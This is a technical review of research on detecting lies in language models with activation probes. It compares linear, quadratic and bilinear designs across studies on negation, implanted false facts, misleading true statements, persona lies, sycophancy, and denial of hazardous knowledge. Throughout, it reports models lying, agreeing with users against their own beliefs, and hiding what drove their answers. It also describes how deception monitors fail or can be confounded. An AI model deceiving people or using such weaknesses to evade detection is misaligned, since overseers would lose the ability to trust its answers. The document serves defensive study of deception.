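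Sturgeon and colleagues also tested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly much more widely. This raised the probe's score for false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the false claims in a broader set. The claims differ from those in the role-play tests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a larger shift in the probe's score did not guarantee a firmer defence. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may also respond partly to how plausible a statement sounds.

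These results support von Klinski and colleagues' choice to judge claims made by a prompted persona against the model's ordinary answers. After deeper training, the original model's answers are no longer a reliable standard, so it is better to question the trained model itself and leave out claims on which the tests of belief disagree.

Implanting false facts allows a more controlled study of the same question. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false facts, one at a time, by three methods: a persuasive system prompt, direct edits to the model's weights, and fine-tuning on 40,000 generated documents that treat the fact as true. Weight editing worked poorly throughout. Prompted models used the false fact in practical tasks and estimates, but often abandoned it when told to examine their beliefs or when another model argued against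 it. Models fine-tuned on the documents usually kept it, and their representations of it, as measured by linear probes, resembled those of genuine knowledge.

The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model fine-tuned to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Whether this model "believes" the law depends on the test, so researchers reporting on a lie detector have to state which test they used to assign the label.

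Plausible implanted facts could fill the two missing cells. One implanted fact in the study is that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. A model that believes this can assert it sincerely or lie about it when instructed, and the unmodified model can do the same with the opposite belief. One could fine-tune two copies of the model, each on a different half of the facts, so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting fine-tuning.

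### True statements that mislead

Some deception involves no mismatch between belief and assertion. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, cites the testimony of Samuel Bronston. When asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, Bronston replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had a personal account.

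Berger wrote similar answers to 97 questions. For a question about what hippopotamuses eat, the misleading answer is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. When given two examples and told to deceive without lying, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading answer 74 times, Llama-3.1-8B 67 times, and Mistral-7B 22 times.

He then tested truth probes on honest, false and misleading answers. Probes trained on isolated statements flagged 84% of Llama's false answers, 54% of the misleading ones and 23% of the honest ones. Probes trained on statements placed after a question flagged more of the misleading answers (74%) and fewer of the honest ones (7%). Gemma showed the same pattern, but for Mistral the probe trained on dialogues flagged more misleading answers (82%) than false ones (65%).

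A probe that flags so many true statements must be responding to something besides falsehood, perhaps how well an answer fits its question. That may help to catch deception, but it is a fault in a probe meant to detect a mismatch between belief and assertion. The test data for such a probe should therefore include true but misleading statements, labelled as matches.

To catch deception in general, one can replace the literal assertion with what the reply implies. Bronston's reply then becomes "I never had a personal account", which conflicts with his belief. But someone has to decide what each reply implies, and that depends on what the listener already knows. Berger suggests probing the model's representation of its listener's beliefs, which would add a third term to the relation.

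## How far a single linear direction gets

No weighted sum of belief and assertion can detect a mismatch between them, but a linear probe may not have to compare the two itself. A language model processes a sentence it has produced like any other text, and its activation at the end of the sentence may represent whether the sentence is true. If so, the model has already compared the assertion with its belief, and the probe only has to read whether the model represents the sentence as true.

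### A lie as a sentence the model takes to be false

As before, let u be the model's belief about a proposition and v its assertion, each +1 or −1. If the sentence affirms the proposition, the model should take the sentence to be true when u is +1. If the sentence denies it, the model should take the sentence to be true when u is −1. Either way, the judged truth of the sentence is the product uv. For the proposition "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the four cells are:

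| The model believes it | The model's sentence | u | v | Judged truth of the sentence, uv | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | "Canberra is the capital" | +1 | +1 | +1 (true) | no |
| yes | "Canberra is not the capital" | +1 | −1 | −1 (false) | yes |
| no | "Canberra is the capital" | −1 | +1 | −1 (false) | yes |
| no | "Canberra is not the capital" | −1 | −1 | +1 (true) | no |

The last two columns match in every row, so a direction for "this sentence is true" separates lies from honest answers in all four cells. The 75% limit on accuracy no longer applies, because it assumed a probe given only u and v. There is also an ordinary reason for a network to compute the product, since judging whether "Canberra is not the capital" is true requires combining a fact about Canberra with the word "not".

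The reduction works only if the activation comes after the claim is complete, because at the end of the question there is no claim to evaluate. The activation must also encode whether the claim is true by the model's own beliefs. If a model playing a flat-earther encodes truth according to the character's beliefs instead, a truth direction will classify "the Earth is flat" as honest.

Researchers also usually fit truth directions to statements labelled by whether they are actually true. These labels differ from the model's judgments only where the model is wrong, so without such statements in the dataset, researchers can't tell whether a fitted direction tracks actual truth or what the model judges to be true.

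### A general truth direction and one that flips

Probes trained on plain statements such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" often fail on negated ones. To find out why, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, collected true and false statements on six topics, including city locations, chemical symbols and Spanish vocabulary, and negated each one by inserting "not". They gave the statements to Llama 3 8B one at a time and took the activation at the final token in layer 12. They then approximated each activation a as

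a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector μ is the average activation for that topic and sentence type. Least squares gives the other two vectors. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for every statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does the same when the statement is affirmative, but it runs the opposite way when the statement contains "not".

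The direction t_G separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. Along t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

The equation can also be interpreted in terms of belief and assertion, though Bürger and colleagues do not do so. If we treat the statement without "not" as the proposition, then u is the model's belief about it and p corresponds to v. For a fact the model knows, τ = uv, and so τp = uv·v = u. The polarity-sensitive direction thus carries the belief about the underlying proposition, the general direction carries the match between belief and assertion, and μ absorbs the assertion. The product uv, which a weighted sum could not have computed, already has its own direction. The model was reading other people's sentences, so this is evidence about how models process statements but not yet about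 how they lie.

It also explains the failures on negation. If all the training statements are affirmative, u and uv are identical, and a probe has no reason to prefer one over the other. Suppose it learns the sum t_G + t_P, and suppose the two vectors are perpendicular with lengths g and h. Leaving out μ, its scores are

- affirmative statements: τ(g² + h²)
- negated statements: τ(g² − h²)

When the lengths g and h are equal, the probe does no better than chance on negated statements, and when h is greater than g, it ranks them backwards. Adding negated statements to the training data fixes this and keeps the probe linear.

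Bürger and colleagues tested whether representing truth takes more than two directions. To remove unrelated variation, they averaged the activations of true statements and of false statements separately within each topic. The first two principal components of these averages explained over 60% of their variance and nearly coincided with t_G and t_P (cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97). Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a substantial third component. In the raw activations, however, the same two components explained only about 10% of the variance. After both directions were removed, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it did not generalize to other topics. A truth probe trained on one topic can therefore rely on cues specific to that topic.

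Their lie detector projects an activation onto t_G and onto a direction that separates affirmative from negated sentences, then applies logistic regression to the two numbers. The second number only shifts the cut-off for the first. Both numbers are weighted sums of the activation's entries, and logistic regression thresholds a weighted sum of the two, so the detector is an ordinary linear probe fitted in an unusual way.

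In the test on lies, Llama 3 8B played characters, such as an estate agent selling a house, who either had or lacked a motive to lie. Bürger sorted the 208 replies by hand and judged 49 to be clear lies and 55 to be clearly truthful. The detector classified 93.8% of these correctly. Using the difference between class means as the direction gave 90.5%, logistic regression 79%, and Contrast-Consistent Search 73%. All four methods are linear and learned from simple factual statements, so the 21-point spread comes from how each one finds its direction.

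The test is less demanding than it looks, because about half of the replies were too ambiguous to count. In the example Bürger and colleagues print, the agent denies knowing of any pests in both versions, but only the lying version's prompt mentions termites. The agent asserts the same thing both times, so the prompt alone determines whether it is lying. A probe could succeed here by detecting the hidden problem or the sales pressure.

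### Do models store exclusive-ors in general?

*Compressed Computation* discusses a 2024 observation by the researcher Samuel Marks that models commonly store products of features even when, unlike the truth of a negated sentence, those products have no obvious use. He took a set of statements about cities, some containing "not", and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. A linear probe on layer 14 of Llama 2 13B classified almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" occurred in a text (their exclusive-or). After he shuffled the network's weights, a probe could still read each feature, but its accuracy on the exclusive-or no longer exceeded 75%, the most that a weighted sum of the two can reach. So the stored product depends on what the network learned, and random mixing of features doesn't explain it.

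This is encouraging for linear lie detection, since it suggests that the exclusive-or of belief and assertion may be stored too. But if a probe is trained to detect feature *a* on data in which feature *b* never varies, the exclusive-or of *a* and *b* predicts the labels as well as *a* does, and the probe may learn a mixture of the two. If both directions are equally strong, the mixture's accuracy falls to chance when *b* changes, by the same algebra as for negation. Taken at face value, this would mean that linear probes never transfer to data that differ in any stored feature.

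In practice, linear probes often transfer to new contexts. A truth probe trained on Marks's "Alice:" statements worked well on the "Bob:" statements, though transfer from plain to negated statements was much worse. Probes probably transfer because most exclusive-ors are weak. In Marks's data, negation and the speaker's name appeared in the first and third principal components, while their exclusive-or appeared only from about the sixth.

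Several explanations could account for storage without any purpose. Two features may share attention heads or neurons, so that the network represents one slightly differently when the other is present. In thousands of dimensions, a small but systematic difference is enough for a probe. Alternatively, the exclusive-or may be a by-product of a more useful operation. If *a* and *b* are 0 or 1, then

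a XOR b = a + b − 2ab

so a network that stores "both *a* and *b*" along some direction makes the exclusive-or linearly readable at no further cost. A network might also compute many combinations early because it doesn't yet know which ones later layers will need.

*Compressed Computation* supports the by-product account with a toy network trained to compute "and" for pairs of inputs. A probe can read both an input and its exclusive-or with another input from the network's neurons, but it needs larger weights for the exclusive-or. In the worked example, the squared weights add up to about 267 for the exclusive-or and 46 for the input. Most probes are trained with a penalty on large weights, which favours the input when both fit the labels.

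There is little evidence outside this one setting. An informal attempt with product reviews on another model reached no more than 75% accuracy, and in the very small Pythia-70M a probe exceeded 75% only in the last layer. Some products that seem useless may be useful, since combining a feature with "not" is part of understanding negation. A weakly stored product matters in practice for detecting lies, because if belief or assertion alone predicts most of the labels, a penalised linear probe will rely on that, even when the mismatch between the two can be read from the same activation.

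### Deception probes whose training pairs contain no lie

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for linear deception probes. As von Klinski and colleagues describe it, one of the training sets presents each true scientific fact twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The probe learns to distinguish the two versions using the activations on the fact itself. *Representation Engineering* derives its honesty direction from nearly the same pairs.

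In these pairs, the label depends only on the instruction. The statement is true in both versions, so if the model has learned the fact, belief and assertion agree in every training example. The probe can still do well when deceptive replies follow prompts that invite deception, which may be common in tests of deception.

AUROC also doesn't measure how many lies a detector would catch at a given cut-off. A 2026 re-analysis reported a detection rate of 73.2% with the cut-off set for 1% false positives.

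Instructions can also lead a probe to track the assertion. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports that linear probes could predict the "True" or "False" a model was told to output under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. Such a probe reads v, so a direction that seemed to represent truth under truthful instructions appears to flip under deceptive ones, as with the perfect aliasing in Jayabahu's game.

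### Personas and planted confounders

Von Klinski and colleagues ran the broadest test of single directions so far. They had Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answer 1,486 yes/no questions twice, for a total of 8,916 replies. Each model answered once as the ordinary assistant and once as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, such as a Ptolemaic astronomer or a Party member from Orwell's *1984*.

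In the own-prompt condition, each reply follows the prompt that produced it. The prompt then gives the label away, because false replies always follow a character prompt. In the shared-prompt condition, both replies to a question follow the same character prompt, so only the reply can distinguish them. Three further datasets set truth against something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** A quiz awards points for wrong answers, and the model sees many rounds in which wrong answers win. By the final question, the false answer is more probable than the true one in every test item.
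- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her. The true answer contradicts Nora.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The correct answer comes in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets. Other items swap the two kinds of bracket.

These are the AUROCs for ranking true replies above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B:

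| Training data of the probe | Own prompt | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, negations and forced-opposite answers (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Facts and negations, no chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Facts and negations, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
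| True facts after honest or untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with or without a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
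| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

Von Klinski and colleagues count eight earlier probes, but these take up nine rows because the probe trained on facts and negations appears in both its original version and a chat version they adapted from it. All ten probes are linear.

On the compliance test, eight of the nine earlier probes scored below chance, most of them far below. Every true answer in this test breaks the instruction, so an AUROC of 0.105 for truth is equivalent to 0.895 for obedience. These directions seem to track something like "this is a proper answer", which covers both truth and obedience. Likelihood can't fully explain the scores, even though answers in the wrong format are presumably also improbable, because the chat version of the facts probe scored 1.000 when truth and likelihood were opposed.

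The results vary by model. On Gemma 3, seven of the nine earlier probes scored below chance on compliance, compared with four on Gemma 4. The "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confounder tests on Gemma 4, so the paper's main claim, that every earlier probe fails at least one of these tests, holds for Llama but not for all three models. The same probe scored 0.171 in the shared-prompt condition, so at least one more confounder affects it.

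The probe may have failed because of whose belief counts, the model's or the character's. A model playing a conspiracy theorist who has just said that the Moon landing was real would naturally answer yes to "Did you lie?", because the character believes it was fake. A further test placed both replies after the ordinary assistant prompt instead, and the probe's AUROC on Llama rose from 0.328 to 0.991. This result also rules out the explanation that the probe failed merely because some replies had been moved away from their original prompt.

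### Same form, better data

The new probe shows most clearly that much of the trouble lay outside the linear form. Von Klinski and colleagues started from the facts-and-negations probe and changed one thing at a time:

| Version, each building on the one above | Own prompt | Shared prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at the statement's last token | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Activation at the end-of-turn token | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.164 |
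| Chat format added | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Forced-opposite answers added | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 |

Moving the probe to the token that ends the turn accounts for most of the improvement on personas. The forced-opposite answers account for the rest, and for all of the improvement on compliance. In one such example, the system prompt instructs the model to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive. Other examples instruct the model to answer "Yes" to a question whose true answer is "No". The obedient answer is always false, and the model gives it more than 99% of the probability, so the probe can't use obedience or likelihood as a proxy for truth.

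This addition may help for another reason. In a forced-opposite example, the claim is split between the question and a one-word reply. True and false propositions each occur with both "Yes" and "No", so neither the proposition nor the reply alone predicts the label. The probe can fit these examples only if the network has stored the result of comparing the proposition with the reply.

The persona questions are nearly balanced, with "yes" the true answer to 707 and "no" to 779, and each question has both a true and a false reply. A weighted sum of the proposition's truth and the reply's direction would therefore score close to 0.5. The new probe scores 0.976 under shared prompts, which is good evidence that Llama stores the product of the two by the end of its turn.

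Style could account for part of that score. The ordinary assistant wrote the true replies and the characters wrote the false ones, and a conspiracy theorist's "It's obvious that…" sounds different from an appeal to expert consensus. But the probe's training data contained no such voices, and in the Nora test the true and false answers differ only in a number. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect confounder scores are weaker evidence, because they designed the training data with those confounders in mind.

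The probe sometimes did less well on the other models. Its lowest average was 0.900, for shared prompts on Gemma 3, where the probe trained on truthful and dishonest replies to one prompt reached 0.934. Its worst results on all three models were for fictional characters, including a score of 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books on Gemma 3. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models were trained on so much text about these fictional worlds that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real one. The data include only questions that the ordinary assistant answers correctly, so these scores don't measure how the probe would classify a false belief.

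### More flexible probes on the same lies

If linearity were limiting lie detectors, a quadratic probe trained on the same data should do better. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tried this in *Beyond Liars' Bench* with Mistral Small 3.1 24B and Gemma 2 27B. Their training data included 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They tested the probes on four other kinds of lie: claiming to be human or an AI when the model believes otherwise, hiding knowledge of the user's gender, picking wrong answers to questions about biological or cyber weapons, and denying hazardous knowledge.

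The average AUROCs over the four test sets were as follows. The Mistral figures also average over two layers.

| Probe | Mistral | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Quadratic | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Truth and polarity directions | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Difference between class means | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Linear, trained on half of each test set, at a follow-up question | 0.93 | 0.77 |

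The quadratic probe did worse than logistic regression on Mistral and somewhat better on Gemma 2. Nearly all the gain on Gemma 2 came from the lies about hazardous knowledge, where the quadratic probe's AUROC was 0.54, roughly chance, and logistic regression's was 0.35, meaning it tended to rank examples the wrong way round. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that more expressive probes help only in some cases. They ran no significance tests, and differences this small may mean little.

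On Mistral, nearly every probe ranked the lies about hazardous knowledge backwards, with AUROCs of 0.12 to 0.19. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents a safety-driven denial in the opposite way to a direct fabrication. The compliance results suggest a simpler possibility, that the probe directions partly track proper behaviour. Safety training encourages the model to deny hazardous knowledge, so such a direction would score the lie as the better answer.

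The comparison also puts the quadratic probe at a disadvantage. Moustafa and colleagues trained on the activations of single tokens but averaged the activations over the whole reply before scoring it. A linear probe's weighted sum is the same whether the averaging happens before or after scoring, but a quadratic probe's can change. For example, if a feature is +1 at one token and −1 at the next, its square averages 1, but the square of its average is 0. The training data also didn't clearly require a product, and if a simpler cue fits the examples, a quadratic probe can learn that cue instead.

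In the last row of the table, a linear probe can separate most of these lies when it is trained on the same kind of lie. These probes also use different activations, taken after the model was asked whether its last response was deceptive, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. A probe can also succeed within one test set by using a shortcut. For example, every lie about the user's gender is a denial of knowing it, so a probe could separate those lies by detecting denials.

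Moustafa and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using only logistic regression. They trained it on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations, all three together, or none. The best training set depended on the test set and the layer, but it was never the full mixture. More variety doesn't help by itself if the same shortcuts still work on the added examples.

### Which failures come from the linear form

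To show that a linear probe fails because it is linear, one has to show that a probe with product terms succeeds on the same activations and labels where a well-trained linear probe fails. Huang and colleagues showed this for coloured shapes in images, but none of these studies shows it for lies.

Linear probes stopped failing on negated statements and on compliance once researchers added the missing combinations to the training data, so the training data caused those failures. The original facts probe had weak persona scores mostly because of the token it read. The cause of the poor transfer between kinds of lie is still unknown, because the only comparison with a quadratic probe used unbalanced data and lacked a suitable way of scoring whole replies.

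The probe's form should matter where the network has not stored the product. This could happen when a probe has to flag a sentence before it is finished, or when playing a role leads the model to evaluate its words against the character's beliefs. In the second case, a linear probe at the end of the reply may classify the sentence as true, and a quadratic probe on the same activation will do no better unless the model's ordinary belief is still present there. If it is not, the belief may have to come from another activation, such as one from a separate conversation without the role.

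## Comparing a belief reading with an assertion

When belief and assertion come from different places, a detector has to compare them. The simplest design uses a probe only for the belief and takes the assertion from the text of the reply. A more complex design reads both from activations and combines the readings by a fixed rule. The most complex design learns the comparison, using a low-rank bilinear or distance probe on the pair of representations.

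### Taking the assertion from the text

Suppose a user asks whether Canberra is the capital of Australia and the model answers "No". The text gives the assertion, v = −1, without a probe. A linear probe on an activation x from before the answer gives a belief score p·x, which is positive if the model takes the proposition to be true. The detector's score is

−v(p·x)

which is positive when belief and assertion differ. The score contains a product, but nobody has to fit it, because the text only sets the sign of an ordinary linear probe.

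This design needs 4,096 weights and only belief labels, but its training data should still include lies. If the model's belief and answer match in every training example, the probe could learn to predict the answer instead of the belief. It would then always agree with the text and never flag a lie.

If the belief reading is right 90% of the time and the text gives the assertion without error, the comparison is also right 90% of the time, against the 82% worked out earlier for two independent readings of that accuracy. In general, independent readings with accuracies a and b give a comparison with accuracy

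ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

so two equally good readings must each be right about 94.7% of the time for their comparison to reach 90%. A linear probe at the end of the reply, which reads the model's judgment of its own sentence, also makes just one reading. Belief plus text beats it only if the belief is easier to read than that judgment.

Errors in the two readings are rarely independent. Some kinds of dependence help, because the comparison is still correct when both readings are wrong. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors raises the comparison's accuracy from 82% to 91%. But if the belief probe's reading switches to match the assertion in half of all lies, the detector misses those lies, while its accuracy on honest answers stays the same. Tran's probe suggests this could happen, because its score rose when a model repeated a wrong answer.

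The gap between 82% and 90% accuracy matters more when lies are rare. Suppose one reply in 100 is a lie and the detector is equally accurate on lies and honest replies. At 90% accuracy, about 8% of flagged replies are lies, and at 82%, about 4% are. Either detector would need a much stricter cut-off.

### When the text does not settle the assertion

A language model can fail to give a readable answer even to a yes/no question. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer with exactly one word, YES or NO, but 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither.

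Hedged answers are harder to code. "Possibly, though I'm not certain" asserts less than "yes", so one could give it a value of 0.4 instead of 1. But a model that is sure of a fact and claims to be unsure also states something it believes to be false, and a yes/no code for the fact can't record that. To capture this, the proposition to test is "the model is sure of this", and the belief label could come from how consistently the model answers a neutral question.

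A long reply may contain one lie among many true statements. If a detector checks ten claims and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones, an honest reply passes all ten checks only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A person or a second language model also has to find the claims, including implied ones like Bronston's. If that model identifies the assertion correctly 95% of the time and the belief reading is right 90% of the time, the comparison is right 86% of the time. A probe for the assertion improves on this only if it is more than 95% accurate or if its errors tend to coincide with the belief probe's.

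### Reading both terms from activations

The rule for combining a belief score with an assertion score matters. Suppose the belief score is 3, indicating high confidence, and the assertion score is 1. Their product is 3, which indicates clear agreement. Their squared difference is 4, the same as for a belief score of 1 and an assertion score of −1, so by that measure an honest answer about a well-known fact looks the same as a lie.

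Converting both scores to probabilities avoids this. If p is the probability that the model believes the proposition and q the probability that its output affirms it, then with independent errors the probability of a mismatch is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

For p = 0.95 and q = 0.9, this is 0.14. If p is 0.5, the result is 0.5 whatever the assertion is, so an unclear belief never counts as strong evidence of a lie.

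Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, use plain subtraction. They first show a model a question with a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is correct, then train a linear probe to separate right answers from wrong ones. The probe reads activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In a second conversation, the user suggests a wrong answer, and the model writes a short explanation and then a verdict on whether the user is correct.

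The belief score T is the probe's score for the right answer in the neutral conversation. The explanation score F is the same probe's score on the average features of the model's reply in the second conversation. After rescaling both to the same mean and spread, Shiromani and colleagues compute the gap, H = T − F. These are the AUROCs for detecting that the model agreed with the user:

| Model | Gap, T − F | T alone | F alone | F with its sign reversed |
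|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.731 | 0.575 | 0.237 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.549 | 0.534 | 0.468 | 0.532 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.587 | 0.494 | 0.361 | 0.639 |

Shiromani and colleagues call F a poor predictor because its AUROC is at or below chance. But the gap contains −F, so the fair comparison is with F reversed, which has a higher AUROC than the gap on Gemma and Llama. On Qwen, the gap's AUROC is 0.017 higher. The uncertainty intervals overlap on all three models, so these results don't show a clear gain from the belief term. Reversed F is a single-direction lie detector, since it applies a truth direction to what the model wrote.

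The belief term, T, adds little because it always measures the model's response to the right answer. If the model knows the fact, T should be high in every example and only the explanation term, F, varies, so subtraction can be enough. Subtraction would fail for a model that believes the wrong answer but endorses the right one. T would then be low and F high, making the gap strongly negative even though this is just as much a mismatch. Shiromani and colleagues found few examples with that pattern.

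A bigger problem is that the label comes from the verdict at the end of the reply, so a program that reads the last line would get an AUROC of 1 without any activations. The same is true in the subset where the probe indicates that the model knows the right answer, because the label there is still the verdict. The experiment is more a test of whether activations carry the verdict than of whether the model believed something other than its verdict.

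Fine-tuning the autoencoder on part of the same benchmark raised the gap's AUROC to 0.964 on Gemma 7B and 0.943 on Mistral 7B. Shiromani and colleagues caution that these versions are specialised and may not work on other forms of deception. They report results only for the gap, so the contribution of the belief term is unknown.

Subtraction can also compare one probe's readings across two runs. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) changed the information given to a forecasting model, by removing an article or adding a distraction, and compared the change in a probe's reading with the change in the stated forecast. Across 1,792 cases, the two changes had a rank correlation of 0.565 and went in the same direction 83.6% of the time. In the 107 cases where the forecast moved but the written reasoning did not reflect the change, the directions agreed 78.5% of the time. This agreement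 can help find reasoning that omits what changed the forecast. A belief probe used to detect lies, however, must give the same reading when only the assertion changes.

### When a disagreement is not a lie

When a probe contradicts a model's answer, the model may be lying, but there are several more ordinary explanations. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined them in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. A linear probe was more accurate than the models' own answers on all three datasets tested. For GPT-J, the probe was 88.6% accurate on science questions, compared with 84.1% for the model's answers, and 71.0% accurate on a set of factual claims, compared with 50.4%.

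Liu and colleagues then looked at how confident the probe and the model were. In many disagreements, the model was confidently wrong while the probe was unsure, or the two did well on different questions. Cases where both were confident and the probe was right were common only on the factual claims, where the probe also made many errors. Averaging the probe's and the model's probabilities beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons, so the models' answers contained information that the probe lacked. The models are long out of date, but a detector should still distinguish a confident disagreement from an uncertain one.

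Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, come closer to a relational design. They fit two linear probes to the same activation just before the answer. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose, often with over 90% accuracy. In late layers the two probes use nearly perpendicular directions, which supports giving belief and assertion separate maps.

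On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, the knowledge probe for Llama 3.1 8B was right on 76.3% of questions and the model on 56.7%. They chose the same option on 62.1% and disagreed on the other 37.9%. The share of questions that only the probe got right was 19.6 percentage points larger than the share that only the model got right. Together these shares can't exceed 37.9%, so the probe alone was right on at most 28.75% of questions, and it was wrong in at least 24% of the disagreements. Even if the model's beliefs were always true, it would be a mistake to treat every disagreement as a lie.

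The knowledge probe may not measure belief. Park and colleagues train it on correct answers from the same benchmark, so it can learn which kinds of options tend to be correct. In a benchmark on social bias, "undetermined" is the right answer to about half of the questions. Llama chose it 13–27% of the time, and the knowledge probes chose it 38–51%. Park and colleagues suggest that models override what they know with a preference for definite answers. But a probe could also have learned from the labels that "undetermined" is often correct. The probes' limited transfer between datasets fits that explanation.

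Shifting activations so that the prediction reading matched the knowledge reading raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%. This is good evidence that the prediction directions affect the output, but weaker evidence about belief. The method feeds the probe's answer into the model, so a probe that had learned patterns specific to the benchmark would also raise accuracy.

The most ordinary explanation for a mismatch between a belief reading and an assertion is a badly placed cut-off. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time. A linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. Much of this seemingly concealed knowledge was also present in the model's output scores. The model's margin, which is its score for YES minus its score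 for NO just before answering, had an AUROC of 0.887. The margin tended to be higher for valid conclusions, but it was positive for all 1,200, so the model always chose YES. Moving the cut-off, with no access to activations, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

At 8 billion parameters, the margin reached 0.980 and the probe 0.989. A belief probe should therefore have to beat the margin before anyone credits it with finding something the model conceals. But when Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the margin's AUROC for a 4-billion-parameter model fell as low as 0.03, because the model attached the letters to the wrong verdicts.

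In this example, the number of lies also depends on how belief is tested. The small model believed all 1,200 conclusions and told no lies if belief means its answer to a neutral question, but it lied about most of the 600 invalid ones if belief means the probe's reading. The second seems the worse description, since a misplaced cut-off explains most of the gap.

Comparing a probe with an output also requires comparable measures. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen 2.5 7B's internal representation of medical emergencies and its replies to patients. They subtract the share of hazards flagged in the replies (45%) from a probe's AUROC (98.2%). An AUROC summarizes performance across all cut-offs, so subtracting a detection rate from it has no clear meaning.

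The probe's score may also be too high. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only detected which cases the doctor wrote would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

### Learning the comparison

A bilinear probe on the pair may find features that separately fitted readings miss. One can test this by starting training from the two fitted readings, with W = pqᵀ, so that the probe begins as their product. Any later gain on new propositions comes from learning the comparison, while a gain that appears only on familiar topics probably comes from a shortcut.

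Raising the rank helps less often than one might expect. Suppose the network represents belief along one direction for geography and another for chemistry, but assertion always along q. The two products then collapse into one:

(p₁·x)(q·y) + (p₂·x)(q·y) = ((p₁ + p₂)·x)(q·y)

A second product adds something only if the assertion's direction also changes. A distance probe with two maps, ‖Bx − Cy‖², needs bounded readings so that a very confident belief doesn't count as a mismatch.

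No published study appears to have fitted bilinear, distance and linear probes to the same labelled pairs of belief and assertion. The closest is *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which used hints to push models away from answers they had given in all ten neutral trials. A probe with bilinear features detected the switched answers better than linear probes and small networks did, but it also took many tokens as input where the others took one, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the bilinear features.

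### A head-to-head test

A fair test needs equal numbers of replies in all four cells, including sincere errors and lies about false beliefs. It also needs a belief label that doesn't favor one of the methods being compared. Von Klinski and colleagues sample five neutral answers to each question to establish what the model believes. If such answers define the label, asking the neutral question again and comparing the new answer with the reply will outperform almost any probe.

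Probes are most useful when a model would also give the same false answer to the neutral question. Cooney and colleagues divide evidence of belief into behaviour, internal activity and knowledge of what training instilled, and consider none of these sufficient alone. Labels for this test could combine indirect behaviour with knowledge of which facts were implanted. They should leave out internal activity, because the probes being tested rely on it.

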